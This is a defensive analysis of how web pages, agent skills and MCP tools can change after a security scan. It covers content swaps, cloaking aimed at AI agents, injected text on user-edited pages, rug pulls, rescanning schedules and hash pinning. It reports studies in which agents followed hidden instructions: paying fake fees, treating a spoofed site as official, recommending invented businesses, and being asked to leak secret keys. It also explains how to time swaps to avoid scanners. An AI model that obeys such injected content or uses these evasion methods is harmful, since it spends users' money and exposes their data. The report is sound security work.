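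After the scan, a website can also add a redirect that sends visitors to another address. According to *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools*, Claude Code automatically followed redirects within the same host. If a redirect led to a different host, the tool returned the new address, and Claude had to make another request if it trusted that host. This prevents an automatic move to an unknown site, but the model may have to decide without a scan verdict on the new page. On a site with many authors, a redirect within the same host could still lead to someone else's content.

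Developers often cannot scan the exact text that the model will read. Anthropic's servers normally fetch the page and add it to the conversation while processing the developer's request, so the developer's scanner cannot inspect it first. The developer could scan the page through a separate request, but the website might return something different. By default, the response includes the fetched page, so the developer can see it afterward. Anthropic also describes a newer setting that can leave out pages that Claude's code has already processed, in which case the developer never sees them. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues could not fully test their attack on OpenAI's and Google's research agents because they could not intercept what the companies' servers retrieved.

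Agents also do things that the scanned file does not spell out. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) compared the code in a sample of skill files with the commands that Claude Sonnet 5 ran while following them. Of 144 commands from 39 skills, 98.6% did not match the file word for word. In one case, a documented step failed, so the agent downloaded the file and inspected it separately. A scan can still be useful when only the wording differs, but a system that permits only commands copied exactly from the file would block almost all of these. More seriously for scanners, 50 of the commands, about 35%, were of a type that appeared nowhere in the file's code. All 50 came from 14 of the skills.

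## How does the content behind a URL change, and has this been used against AI systems?

Someone can change what a model reads at a URL only if they control at least one part of the system that answers the request. The supplier's page could change because the supplier edited it, a stranger bought the lapsed domain, or an intruder got an employee's password. Monday's scan result is out of date in all three cases, but some of these changes are much easier to make than others, and they leave different evidence.

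| How the content changes | What the person making the change must control | What an outsider could notice |
|---|---|---|
| The owner edits the page | The website | Usually nothing, unless an archive holds an earlier copy |
| A lapsed domain changes hands | The domain's registration | A new registration date and often a new server address |
| An intruder takes over an account or server | A stolen password or a flaw in the site's software | Often nothing, because the operator keeps the login records |
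| A redirect or an embedded file changes | The redirect, its destination or the server that holds the file | A different final address after a redirect; for an embedded file, only the file itself |
| Users edit a shared page | An ordinary account, or sometimes none | Every revision on Wikipedia, but only the latest wording on many forums |
| A reference such as "latest" moves to a new version | The right to publish a new version | An entry in the list of releases, although the link stays the same |

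### Who can change a page

A page's owner can change it without breaking in, and the edit looks like routine maintenance. AIR used this method in its experiment. A "last updated" date on the page is little help in detecting the change, because the owner writes that too.

A change of domain ownership is easier to notice. Registration records usually show when the current registration began, so a system could compare that date with the date of its scan. A date after the scan is only a hint of a new owner, because the same owner may have let the registration lapse and then renewed it, as happened with two of the suspicious domains in CC-3M. Similarly, an attacker can sometimes claim an abandoned account name on a code-hosting service.

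An intruder who takes over an established site or account also gains its reputation. Li and colleagues contrast this with publishing a malicious skill under a lookalike name, which works only if people choose to install it. A hijacked skill reaches its existing users as a routine update. A check on the domain or the publisher's name would find nothing unusual, because neither has changed.

Some pages load text or scripts from other companies' servers, so their content can change while the main file stays the same. A server can also direct AI systems elsewhere through its response headers, which are metadata sent with a page but not displayed by browsers. In *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, Andrews (2026) examined 217 million web responses and found 7,271 sites whose headers pointed AI systems to another resource, such as a file of guidance for language models. A site could change that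 pointer without changing the page's text.

When a reference points to the latest version, the content behind it changes by design. Some agent skills install packages without specifying a version, and some update themselves. The skill for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, includes instructions to check regularly for a new version and download its files again, according to *Technical Report* (2026), a study of threats from agent skills. Anyone who controls Moltbook's website, including an intruder, can therefore change the instructions of every agent that follows this routine.

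### Cloaking

A cloaking server chooses between two versions of a page when a request arrives, so it doesn't need to change anything after the scan. Spammers have long used this to show search engines one page and people another, and phishing sites use it to show security companies a harmless page.

*A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025), the paper behind JFrog's warning about a parallel web for agents, reports one small test on an internal website. The server sent people an ordinary page of programming documentation, but sent visitors it identified as AI agents a version that demanded a secret key from the user's computer. The test used Cursor, a coding agent, with three models: Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attack succeeded "in all cases", but the paper doesn't give the number of trials. The test shows that the attack can work but not how often, and it covers only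 models from 2025.

The test didn't include a security scanner either. Zychlinski's claim that scanners would miss the harmful page depends on the server sending the harmless version by default to any visitor it doesn't recognize as an agent. A scanner that looks like an ordinary browser would receive that version, but if the server mistook the scanner for an agent, it would send the harmful page, which the scanner might block.

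A cloaked page can mislead an AI system without giving it any instructions. *OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025) describes a test by the AI security company SPLX, which put the résumés of five fictional job candidates on separate web pages. For one candidate, the server gave AI tools a more flattering résumé than it gave people. That résumé contained no hidden commands for a scanner to find. Atlas, OpenAI's browser, scored her at 88 out of 100 and ranked her first. When SPLX gave the same model downloaded copies of the résumés that people saw, she scored 26 and came last. The other four candidates received identical scores both times, which suggests that the flattering résumé made the difference, not the switch from web pages to files. SPLX reports only one ranking for each condition.

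Some assistants are harder to target this way than others. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) used unique markers on test websites to trace how chatbots obtain web content. It found that many of the chatbots seemed to take text from search results instead of visiting the sites, and that some that did visit used generic browser labels. A website can't recognize a chatbot that never contacts it, so to reach that chatbot, the site would have to show the altered page to the search engine. Search companies have been fighting that kind of cloaking for years.

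Cloaking doesn't appear in a page's edit history, because nobody has edited the page. The best evidence is a copy of what the agent received. If the agent's operator doesn't keep one, an investigator who opens the address in a browser will probably find only the harmless version.

### Pages that anyone can edit

Someone who cannot buy or break into a website may still be able to add text to one that accepts contributions. Zhang and colleagues studied this with 176 questions on 11 topics, such as canceling a cable subscription, choosing antivirus software and finding a restaurant. They chose topics on which people value community advice and someone could profit from manipulating it, so the questions do not represent web searches in general. They tested three open research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, on these questions, using Google results and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

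The researchers first ran the agents on the unaltered web and recorded the pages that came back. Of these pages, 17–23% came from sites that publish users' contributions, mainly Reddit. For each agent and topic, the researchers picked the page from these sites that appeared most often and wrote a short recommendation for an invented product or business. Whenever a search returned that page, their software added the recommendation to the end of the page's text before the agent read it. In one example, adding 12 words to the search result for a Reddit post led Co-STORM to recommend a nonexistent Mexican restaurant near Austin, among several real ones.

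The table includes every run, even those in which the search did not return an altered page. The researchers altered one page for each agent and topic in the tests with search snippets, and three in the tests with full Reddit threads.

| Agent | Snippets: altered text reached the agent | Snippets: report named the invented entity | Full threads: altered text reached the agent | Full threads: report named the invented entity |
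|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 35.7% | 18.8% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 75.6% | 30.7% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 61.7% | 18.3% |

The invented name appeared only when the altered text had reached the agent, and even then the agents often left the name out. OmniThink was the hardest to influence with snippets because it keeps only the passages most similar to the section it is writing, which sometimes excluded the added text. Results also varied by topic. STORM's report included the name of an invented roadside-assistance company every time STORM received the recommendation, but never the name of an invented cryptocurrency. Each topic had few questions, so these extremes are less reliable than the overall rates.

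Commercial agents may differ considerably in how often they read pages with user contributions. On the same questions, 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research led to such pages, compared with 0.4% for OpenAI's Deep Research. The researchers could see only the pages that these products cited, so the share among all the pages the products read could be higher or lower.

The study simulates a page change after indexing but does not test a real one. In the test with full threads, the search engine selected the page using its unaltered text, and the agent then read a version with added text, as in a split-view swap. The test with snippets simulated a later stage, after the search engine had revisited the page. Neither test included an earlier security scan or any waiting time. Zhang and colleagues say they did not evaluate how search results change over time or how long moderators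 would leave such text in place.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a filter could detect the altered text. Some filters flag passages to which a language model assigns low probability, since attacks on retrieval systems often contain garbled strings of words. The added recommendations were more fluent than ordinary users' posts, so such a filter would tend to discard the genuine posts and keep the false ones. Blocking all sites with user contributions stopped the attack but reduced the average number of pages Co-STORM retrieved from 12.5 to 10.2. An automated judge's score for the reports barely fell, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They warn that the score mostly reflects how well the model writes, so it could stay high even when reports lose useful first-hand advice.

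The researchers ran another experiment after an early draft of their study attracted publicity. A Reddit community about medical supplements had noticed people posting there to manipulate AI answers and had changed its moderation. The researchers put 460 questions about little-tested supplements to Co-STORM, again adding text only in their simulation. The altered text reached the agent 99 times, and 46 of the reports recommended a compound that does not exist. The moderators' experience is evidence that people already try this on real pages, but it does not show how many real answers they have changed or whether any of those pages had passed a scan beforehand.

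### Hostile pages on the public web

Neither Google nor Zscaler, a security company, reports finding a page that passed a scan and then changed before an AI system read it. Split-view swaps against an AI system's retrieval remain unconfirmed outside demonstrations. There is much better evidence that people hide instructions for AI systems on public pages.

In April 2026, Google described a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that publishes monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages each. Software first looked for phrases typical of prompt injections. Many matches came from articles about prompt injection, so Google then used Gemini to check whether each passage was out of place on its page. Finally, people reviewed the results and found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, requests that AI systems stay away, and a smaller number of malicious instructions to steal data or delete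 files. Most seemed to come from individuals experimenting, and Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods published by researchers.

The number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the number of pages behind this percentage, so the absolute increase could be large or small. The search excluded most social media and could have missed instructions that avoided the usual phrases.

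Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two live campaigns. One used fake documentation for a Python package, with hidden text that presented a $3 license fee as a normal step in fixing an error. The other imitated DeBank, a website for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told AI systems to treat the imitation as the official site. The scammers filled their pages with search terms so that people and agents would find them.

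Zscaler tested 26 models on both campaigns. In the first test, four made the payment: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the second, no model accepted the fake DeBank site when it also had the real one. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it read the page alongside other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it read the page alone. Zscaler had built the agent, given it payment tools with no spending limit and run it in a sandbox with no real money, so calling the results "measurable real-world impact" goes too far. The cryptocurrency wallet in the first campaign had received payments, but they were larger than the amount the page requested, so they may have come from earlier scams.

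*Fooling AI Agents* describes a scam advertisement that Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found in December 2025. The advertisement contained hidden text instructing an AI reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed success against a working ad-checking system. A scammer who used a swap would not have to fool the reviewer, because the reviewer would see an honest advertisement and the scam would replace it after approval.

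The security company Forcepoint published its findings in the same week as Google. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Forcepoint's findings included a page with complete instructions for an AI system to make a PayPal payment. Neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, though Forcepoint saw the same injection templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organized tools. Hostile pages therefore exist, but much of what researchers have found is crude, and crude attackers may have little need to swap content if nobody scans their pages.

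### Why an archive can miss swaps and cloaking

A crawl normally stores one copy of each page it visits, f(u, t_c, v_c), where t_c is the time of the crawler's visit and v_c is the crawler. An AI system may visit at another time, and the server may treat it as a different kind of visitor.

Suppose an attacker makes a page harmful for d days and then restores it. If a crawler visits once at a random moment in a period of D days, its chance of copying the harmful version is about d/D, or roughly 3% for one day in 30. A later crawl is more likely to capture the harmful version if the change is permanent. Even then, a single copy can't show that the page was swapped, because it contains no record of what an earlier scanner received.

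Google repeated its search on several editions of the archive but reports only the overall rise in cases. The extra cases could be new pages, edited old pages or pages that the crawler had not visited before. Comparing copies of the same page across editions could reveal some that went from harmless to harmful, but it could not establish whether any AI system had read the harmful version.

Even a visit at the right time may not reveal cloaking. Andrews found 139 sites whose headers recorded whether the server had classified Common Crawl's crawler as an AI bot, and 136 of them had labeled it a bot. These servers already sort visitors in the way cloaking requires, though this does not mean that they sent the crawler different text. A cloaking server would send the archive the harmless version if it treated the crawler as a person or a security scanner, and the harmful version if it treated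 the crawler as an AI agent. The harmful version would then look like any other hostile page. Google's malicious cases could include some cloaked pages, but a single copy is not enough to identify them. Someone would have to request the same page as different visitors and compare the results.

### Tools and skills that change after approval

Changes after approval are better documented in software for agents than on ordinary web pages. In the Model Context Protocol, a server describes its tools to an AI application, and the model uses those descriptions to decide when and how to call each one. A provider can offer a harmless tool, wait for a user to approve it, and then change its description or behavior, which security researchers call a "rug pull".

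As with agent skills, approval often applies to the tool's name, so a provider can keep the name and change the rest without triggering a new approval request, according to *ETDI* (2025), which proposes a defense against this attack. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalog of threats to the protocol, reports that current applications do not alert users when a tool's definition changes.

*MCPGuard* (2025) describes what it calls a "real-world example", which the security company Invariant Labs disclosed. A tool connected to WhatsApp appeared to provide daily trivia, but after a modification it sent the user's chat history to an attacker's phone number. Security companies often build malicious tools to demonstrate a weakness, so this disclosure is not good evidence that criminals had used the tool against anyone.

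Li and colleagues report that Snyk found skills that were harmless at first but whose structure allowed them to receive malicious content once enough people had installed them. This is closer to an actual attack, since it suggests that someone had prepared a swap. Li and colleagues do not say whether the malicious content ever arrived or whether an agent acted on it. AIR completed all of these steps in its experiment, but only as a demonstration.

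Malicious skills are also more likely to depend on remote content. *Technical Report* found that 2.9% of skills on ClawHub, a public marketplace, downloaded code or instructions that someone could change later, compared with 21% of the malicious skills in the study. Remote content is therefore a useful warning sign, though most malicious skills did not rely on it. The study also found that 17.7% of ClawHub skills fetched untrusted outside content of some kind, including forum posts that an attacker could edit even if the skill itself was harmless.

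Attackers have often had no reason to publish something harmless and change it later. In the ClawHavoc campaign, they uploaded skills that already contained software for stealing passwords and other data. Li and colleagues report that the marketplace, ClawHub, accepted uploads from any account more than a week old. ClawHub has since begun to block releases it judges malicious, according to Andrews's company, Signals Corps. If those checks block more openly malicious uploads, attackers will have more reason to change content after publishing it.

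## How much does repeated scanning help?

Rescanning replaces an old verdict with a newer one, but it can catch a swap only if a scan happens while the harmful text is on the page. Suppose the company in the supplier example scans the page every T hours, and its assistant reads the page 40 times a day at even intervals. These numbers and the results calculated from them are illustrative, because there are no measurements of how long real swaps last.

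### Short swaps

Assume for now that the scanner recognizes any harmful text it receives. If an attacker changes the page for d hours, starting at a random point between two scans, the chance that a scan falls inside the swap is

P = min(1, d/T)

A daily scan has a 2/24 chance, or 8.3%, of catching a two-hour swap. Raising that to 90% would take about 11 scans a day.

Repeated scanning may find no trace of a swap if the attacker restores the original text before the next scan, because the scanner then finds the same page twice. As *Change Rate Estimation and Optimal Freshness in Web Page Crawling* (2020) points out, a crawler can tell only whether a page differs from the version it last fetched, not when or how many times it changed in between.

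A shorter swap is harder to catch but reaches fewer people. A two-hour swap affects only three or four of the day's 40 reads. An attacker could repeat it every day at a random hour, but the chance of escaping every daily scan would fall to about half after eight days. By then the assistant would have read the harmful text about 27 times.

Google (2024) reported that most unsafe sites exist for less than 10 minutes, which means many disappear before browsers update their stored lists of dangerous addresses. A daily scan would have a 0.7% chance of catching a ten-minute swap. But Google counted whole sites, not changes to established pages, and someone who controls a page that an assistant already uses may prefer to leave the change in place.

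### Lasting swaps and missed detections

If the attacker never restores the page, a perfect scanner will find the change at the next scan. The average wait is T/2, where T is the time between scans. With daily scans, that is 12 hours, during which AI systems read the changed page an average of 20 times. Scanning twice as often halves both the wait and the number of reads.

Real scanners miss some attacks. If each scan has a probability p of detecting the change, independently of earlier scans, the average wait is

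T/2 + T(1 − p)/p

The first term is the average wait for the first scan. The second is the average number of failed scans, (1 − p)/p, multiplied by the time between scans. With daily scans and p = 0.8, the average total wait is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 days, or 30 reads. With p = 0.2, it is 4.5 days, or 180 reads.

The assumption that repeated scans are independent is often wrong. A detection rate of 80% usually means a scanner caught 80 of 100 different test attacks, not that it would catch any particular attack on 80% of attempts. If it misses an instruction today because none of its rules match the wording, it will probably miss the same instruction tomorrow.

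If a scanner misses 200 of 1,000 lasting swaps on the first scan and each scan is independent, then on average 40 get past the second scan and fewer than one gets past the fifth. If the scanner misses the same 200 every time, they all remain until someone changes the scanner. Most real scanners probably fall between these extremes, because companies update their rules and a scanner that uses a language model may give different results on the same text.

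The skill marketplace ClawHub provides some evidence. OpenClaw, the agent project behind ClawHub, says that the malware-scanning service VirusTotal checks every skill when it is published and again every day, in case a harmless skill becomes malicious, but warns that scanning is "not a silver bullet". Unit 42 examined the marketplace between February and May 2026 and found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. JFrog had publicly identified one of them in March, yet VirusTotal still rated it clean in mid-May. A scanner with an independent 10% chance of detecting the skill each day would miss it for six weeks only about 1% of the time. If the daily scans ran as OpenClaw described, a flaw that affected every scan explains the result much better than chance does. Unit 42 attributes the failure to an evasion method that causes many scanners to skip the file, and this method would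 work equally well every day.

Another of the five skills took its financial recommendations from a remote file, which daily scans of the skill's own files would not cover. In both cases, a different kind of scanner, or one that also read the remote file, would have helped more than scanning more often with the same tool.

### Predictable schedules

The formula d/T assumes that the attacker starts at a random time. If the company always scans at midnight and the attacker knows it, the attacker can change the page just after midnight and restore it just before the next scan. The harmful text would be live for nearly 24 hours, with no chance of detection. The attacker may be able to learn the schedule from the website's request log, if the scanner's visits are recognizable. Hourly scans would limit each swap to just under an hour, but the attacker could change the page again after every scan.

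The company can instead scan at random times, with an average of r scans per hour and no connection between one scan and the next. The chance that at least one scan falls inside the swap is then

P = 1 − exp(−rd)

The table compares three schedules that each average one scan a day, again assuming a perfect detector.

| Length of swap | Reads during the swap | Caught by regular scans at a time unknown to the attacker | Caught by regular scans that the attacker avoids | Caught by random scans |
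|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.3 | 0.7% | 0% | 0.7% |
| 2 hours | 3.3 | 8.3% | 0% | 8.0% |
| 12 hours | 20 | 50% | 0% | 39% |
| Just under 24 hours | 40 | Nearly 100% | 0% | 63% |
| 3 days | 120 | 100% | 100% | 95% |

Random timing makes no real difference for very short swaps. It mainly helps against an attacker who knows the schedule and would otherwise get almost a full day without risk. But because random scans are unevenly spaced, the average wait for a scan after a lasting swap is 1/r, or a full day, which means 40 reads instead of the 20 with evenly spaced scans.

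Game theory leads to a similar answer. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) analyzed a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for control of a computer system, and neither can see who controls it without making a move, which lowers that player's score. When neither player learned anything about the other's timing, evenly spaced moves with a random start beat other schedules with the same average rate. When the attacker could find out when the defender had last moved, even spacing worked badly because the attacker could move immediately afterward. Exponentially distributed intervals, the kind that produce the formula above, removed this advantage because the time of the last move doesn't help predict the next.

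In the game, a move takes back control at once, whereas a scan only inspects the page. This difference matters for the study's suggestion that the defender wait for a fixed period after each move before starting the random interval, which further improved the defender's results in the experiments. If a scanner did this, an attacker who had seen its last visit would know that no scan would come during the fixed period.

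No scanning schedule helps if a cloaking server always sends the scanner the clean version. In that case p is zero, and scanning every minute would only add more "safe" verdicts.

### Ordinary changes to web pages

A scanner that returns often will find many changes, almost all of them harmless. Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon (2026), in *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, collected pages from web searches for about 8,000 questions. They fetched the pages again after about 1, 12 and 24 hours and after 7 days, removed menus and similar material, and compared the main text. For each type of question, they estimated a half-life, the time by which a page has a 50% chance of having changed. For a half-life of h hours, their curve gives the chance that a page changes within 24 hours as 1 − 2^(−24/h). The last column of the table applies this to an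 imaginary index of 10,000 pages.

| Type of question | Half-life | Pages out of 10,000 that differ after a day |
|---|---|---|
| History and definitions | 22 days | About 310 |
| Company facts and policies | 16 days | About 420 |
| News and finance | 15 hours | About 6,700 |
| Live scores and prices | 3 hours | About 9,960 |

These estimates are rough because some pages change constantly and others hardly ever do, and Mansoor and colleagues acknowledge that a single rate cannot describe both kinds well. In the study, 477 pages had changed after one hour and 1,195 after seven days, so the first hour accounted for about 40% of the week's total.

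*A large-scale study of the evolution of web pages* (Fetterly, Manasse and colleagues, 2003) cites an earlier finding that 40% of the pages in one sample changed within a week. But the web has changed a lot since then, and the pages that assistants read are not a random sample of it. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) compared pages cited by AI search products from day to day over nine days, and found no changes for most of the frequently cited domains. The differences it found were consistent with timestamps, advertisements and other material that a server generates anew for each visitor, though the study did not check whether any were real edits.

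A company might want to ignore changes that seem unimportant. Mansoor and colleagues had a small language model judge whether each of 396 changes would make a stored answer wrong, and it flagged only 34.3% of them. This test is sensible for finding outdated answers but poor at detecting attacks. A hidden line telling the assistant to email the plant's service records could leave the instructions for updating the controller correct, so the test would miss it. Ignoring small edits is also risky, since Zhang and colleagues needed only 12 words to put an invented restaurant into an agent's report.

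The scanner therefore has to read every changed page, and even a low rate of false alarms adds up. If 400 pages change each day and the scanner wrongly flags 1% of them, staff will get four false alarms a day, or nearly 1,500 a year. If there is one real swap that year, they will have to find it among those false alarms. At the same rate, an index of news pages with 6,700 changes a day would produce 67 a day.

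### Rescanning after a warning sign

Fixed schedules also waste many visits. Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for their owners, found that 53% of visits by search engines and other well-behaved bots were to pages that had not changed since the bot's last visit. A scanner could avoid many of these visits by returning only when alerted to a possible change, but it would then depend on whoever supplies the alerts.

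| Reason for the rescan | Who controls the evidence | Swaps it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A scheduled or random time | The scanner's operator | Any that end before the next scan |
| A new registration date for the domain | The domain registry | Edits by the existing owner, an intruder or another contributor |
| A different address after a redirect | The website | Edits to a page that keeps its address |
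| Different text | The website | Cloaked pages and swaps that end before the next comparison |
| A notice from the site that a page has changed | The site's owner or the company that delivers its pages | Any change that nobody announces |

A new domain registration is one of the better warning signs, because an attacker who buys a lapsed domain does not control the registry's records. One lookup also covers every page on the domain. The system could suspend its verdicts for that domain until it has rescanned the pages. A patient buyer might keep the pages harmless until after that scan, so the company should keep scanning them more often for some time afterward.

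The scanner has to request a page to notice a new redirect or changed text. Comparing the text with the earlier version can avoid a full scan, but not the visit. In principle, a web server can remove most of the work of the visit too, by answering that the page is the same as the visitor's stored copy. Mansoor and colleagues tried this with 53 servers that supplied the necessary information, and only 11.3% gave this short answer. The others sent the whole page again. A server could also falsely give the short answer when the page had changed.

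Websites' notices that a page has changed are unreliable even when nobody is attacking. In *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025), Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues examined 18.5 million addresses, only 4% of which had any such notices. They checked notices sent through sitemaps, the lists of pages that sites publish for search engines. Fewer than one in five notices matched a real change, and fewer than half of the real changes came with a notice. Notices from a wider set of sites were generally better, but very few pages had nearly perfect ones.

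Busa-Fekete and colleagues designed a crawler that takes these errors into account. If a page changes at an average rate Δ and its site announces a share λ of the changes, the chance that the page is still the same after a time τ without any notice is

exp(−(1 − λ)Δτ)

A crawler that uses change notices estimates a higher chance that a page is unchanged when the site has sent none. For a page with a half-life of 16 days, the chance that it is unchanged after 16 days is 50% if the site doesn't send notices. If the site normally announces half its changes and has sent no notice, the chance rises to about 71%. This estimate is reasonable for a search engine dealing with honest sites. But an attacker who owns the site can leave the swap unannounced, and the crawler would then visit later than if it didn't use notices.

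An intruder may find it harder than the supplier to suppress notices that a page has changed. Cloudflare's *Crawler Hints* describes an opt-in service that takes requests its cache cannot answer as a sign that a page has probably changed, and informs search engines. If the site's owner has turned the service on, an intruder who can only edit pages could trigger a notice without realizing it. The supplier, or anyone who had taken over its Cloudflare account, could turn the service off before making the change.

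## Can hashes and signatures guarantee that the page is the same?

Rescanning on a schedule can miss a short swap because no scan happens at the right moment. Pinning avoids this problem by checking the page every time the assistant fetches it. For the supplier's page, it works as follows:

1. On Monday, the scanner reads x_s and finds it safe. The system computes the hash H(x_s) and stores it with the verdict.
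2. On Friday, the assistant requests the page again and receives x_u.
3. The system computes H(x_u) and compares it with the stored hash.
4. If the two match, the system passes x_u to the model. If they differ, it holds the page back.

Nobody knows a practical way to create a second text with the same hash under a function such as SHA-256, so a match means, for practical purposes, that x_u = x_s. Thursday's edit would cause a mismatch even if it lasted only ten minutes, provided the assistant fetched the page during that time. Unlike rescanning, pinning also works against cloaking, because the hashes differ if the server sends the scanner a harmless page and the assistant a harmful one.

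A match does not show that Monday's text was safe. If the scanner missed a hidden instruction on Monday, the system will accept it again on Friday. Like a scan at the moment of use, the check must cover the same copy that goes to the model. This may be impossible with a hosted fetching tool such as Anthropic's.

The stored hash needs protection too. An intruder who can edit the supplier's page could also replace a hash published on the same website. *Archive Assisted Archival Fixity Verification Framework* (2019) addresses this problem for web archives by publishing the hashes of archived pages to several independent archives. A company that runs its own scanner can keep the hashes on its own computers.

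### How many harmless images would a hash check reject?

Carlini and colleagues measured how many images strict hash matching would reject in Conceptual Captions 3M (CC-3M), one of the datasets in their study. They had the files from a 2018 download and requested the same addresses again in 2023. Of the 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Strict matching would therefore reject 1.8 million of the images still online, or 62%, and leave a third of the original dataset.

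A website can change an image's hash by recompressing the image, cropping it or replacing it with a sharper version. Since a search for real attacks on CC-3M found no malicious domain, nearly all of the 1.8 million rejections would probably have been false alarms.

Someone training a model may accept this loss, because the remaining images can still be enough. The loss is worse for a maintenance assistant if the lost page was the only one about a particular controller. Web pages also change much faster than these images did. Assuming a steady rate of change, the CC-3M figures imply a half-life of about three and a half years, compared with 22 days for the most stable group of pages that Mansoor and colleagues measured.

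### Do people use the datasets' hashes?

After the warning from Carlini and colleagues, the maintainers of CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B added SHA-256 hashes of the images. LAION-5B already had hashes, but only of each image's address and caption, which stay the same whatever image the server returns.

The new hashes detect only changes made after they were computed. Nobody had saved the original image files for LAION-400M, so its hashes were almost certainly computed after many of the images had changed. An image that changed before its hash was computed would pass the check.

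The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the popular downloading program. The check is still available but, according to the program's page on PyPI, a public software registry, it is off by default. The program computes and stores a SHA-256 hash for every image but doesn't otherwise compare it with the dataset's hash. The page recommends the check to users who want to be "extra safe" and warns that it will discard some good images. There appears to be no count of how many users turn it on.

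Experience with two older datasets suggests that many people won't check hashes. PubFig and FaceScrub both came with hashes but no official download program. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each dataset and found only one per dataset that could check the hashes. Users of the PubFig script had to run the check separately.

In 2024, LAION, the organization that publishes the LAION datasets, also compared its hashes with child-protection organizations' lists of known child sexual abuse images. This let it remove 2,236 links without opening any of them. LAION (2024) says the hashes will also keep unchecked images out of new training sets, but they do so only for people who switch on the hash comparison.

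LAION names the hash functions as MD5 and SHA-1, which are older and weaker than SHA-256. The practical attacks on MD5 let someone create two files together that share a hash, but nobody has published a practical way to match the hash of a file that someone else made. A stranger who buys a lapsed domain therefore can't make new images that match the old hashes. *Trainwreck* (2023), a paper on sabotaging image classifiers through their training data, overstates the risk for most swaps when it warns that an attacker may easily pad an altered file until its MD5 hash matches the original's. But a website's owner could prepare a harmless file and a harmful one with the same MD5 hash, wait for the maintainer to record that hash, and then swap the files. SHA-256 prevents both attacks with little extra computation.

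### Hashes that tolerate small changes

A perceptual hash summarizes how an image looks instead of its exact bytes. One common method shrinks the image, reduces it to a broad pattern of light and dark, and encodes the pattern in a short value. Compressing or resizing the image barely affects the pattern, so a program checking the image can accept any version whose value is close enough to the original's. The COYO-700M dataset includes hashes of this kind.

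An attacker can exploit this tolerance by making small adjustments to a harmful picture until its perceptual hash is close to that of the original image. Carlini and colleagues conclude that perceptual hashes would save more of a dataset but would not meaningfully prevent their attack. The weakness is hard to remove because the hash is useful only if many different images have similar values, and the attacker needs to find just one harmful image among them.

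The same approach would work even worse for text, because a measure that tolerates small edits, like an embedding, could miss a single hidden line.

### Which part of a web page should the system hash?

Even archived web pages, which are meant to be preserved unchanged, often produce different hashes when downloaded repeatedly. Aturban, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web*, downloaded 16,627 archived pages from 17 archives 39 times each over 14 months. About 88% of the pages produced more than one hash, and roughly one in six of those produced a different hash every time.

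One government page used a script to choose its banner at random from three pictures. In another case, the researchers' request caused the Internet Archive to save a missing image, so the next download included an image that the first lacked. The study hashed each page together with all its images, scripts and style sheets, an average of 42 files. A different banner would not change what an assistant reads if it reads only the page's text, so hashing only the text should produce fewer mismatches than this study found.

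Suppose the server writes an advertisement and a "last updated" date into the HTML of the supplier's page. The table shows how four changes would affect the hash under three ways of hashing the page.

| What the system hashes | New advertisement | New date | Wrong voltage in the instructions | Hidden command in the advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The raw HTML file | Mismatch | Mismatch | Mismatch | Mismatch |
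| The main text, without menus and advertisements | Match | Mismatch | Mismatch | Match |
| Only the numbered instructions | Match | Match | Mismatch | Match |

The matches in the last column are dangerous if the model receives the whole page. Let g be the program that extracts the chosen text. The system can store H(g(x_s)), compare it with H(g(x_u)), and pass only g(x_u) to the model. The hidden command doesn't reach the model, because g removes the advertisement. If the system checks g(x_u) but passes on x_u, an attacker can put anything in the parts that g leaves out. However, if the system passes on only the instructions, the assistant can't tell an engineer when the supplier last updated the page.

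Both hashes must come from text prepared in the same way. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) describes a scanner for a public registry of Model Context Protocol servers. The scanner removed surrounding spaces from each server's description before hashing it. A later check hashed the descriptions with the spaces left in and wrongly reported 34 of 781 as changed. Similarly, an update to the company's extraction software could make thousands of unchanged pages fail on the same day.

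The system can also hash each part of the page separately and then hash those hashes together, in a structure called a Merkle tree. The combined hash stays the same unless a part changes, and the system can then compare the hashes below it to find that part. Aturban and colleagues used a Merkle tree to find the cause of each mismatch, leaving out details that differ on every visit, such as the header that gives the date and time of the server's response. In the supplier example, the system could use a Merkle tree to find that only the advertisement had changed, then drop it and use the rest.

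### What should happen when the hashes differ?

The strictest policy is to reject the page, which leaves the engineer with no answer from it until someone approves the new version. If the company never updated its hashes, it would lose half of its pages on company facts and policies in about 16 days, based on the half-life Mansoor and colleagues estimated. Rejection also lets attackers remove a page from the assistant's answers by changing a single character.

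If the company has kept Monday's text, the assistant can answer from that copy, though it may be out of date.

The system can also scan the new version and, if it passes, record the new hash and give that same copy to the model. This keeps the index current, and the model reads only text that has been scanned. But protection against a swap then depends on the scanner. If it misses the hidden line, the harmful text gets an approved hash and passes every later hash comparison. The scanner should also check the whole page each time, not just the latest edit. *MCP-38* describes an attack on tools in which small changes each look harmless but together make the tool malicious.

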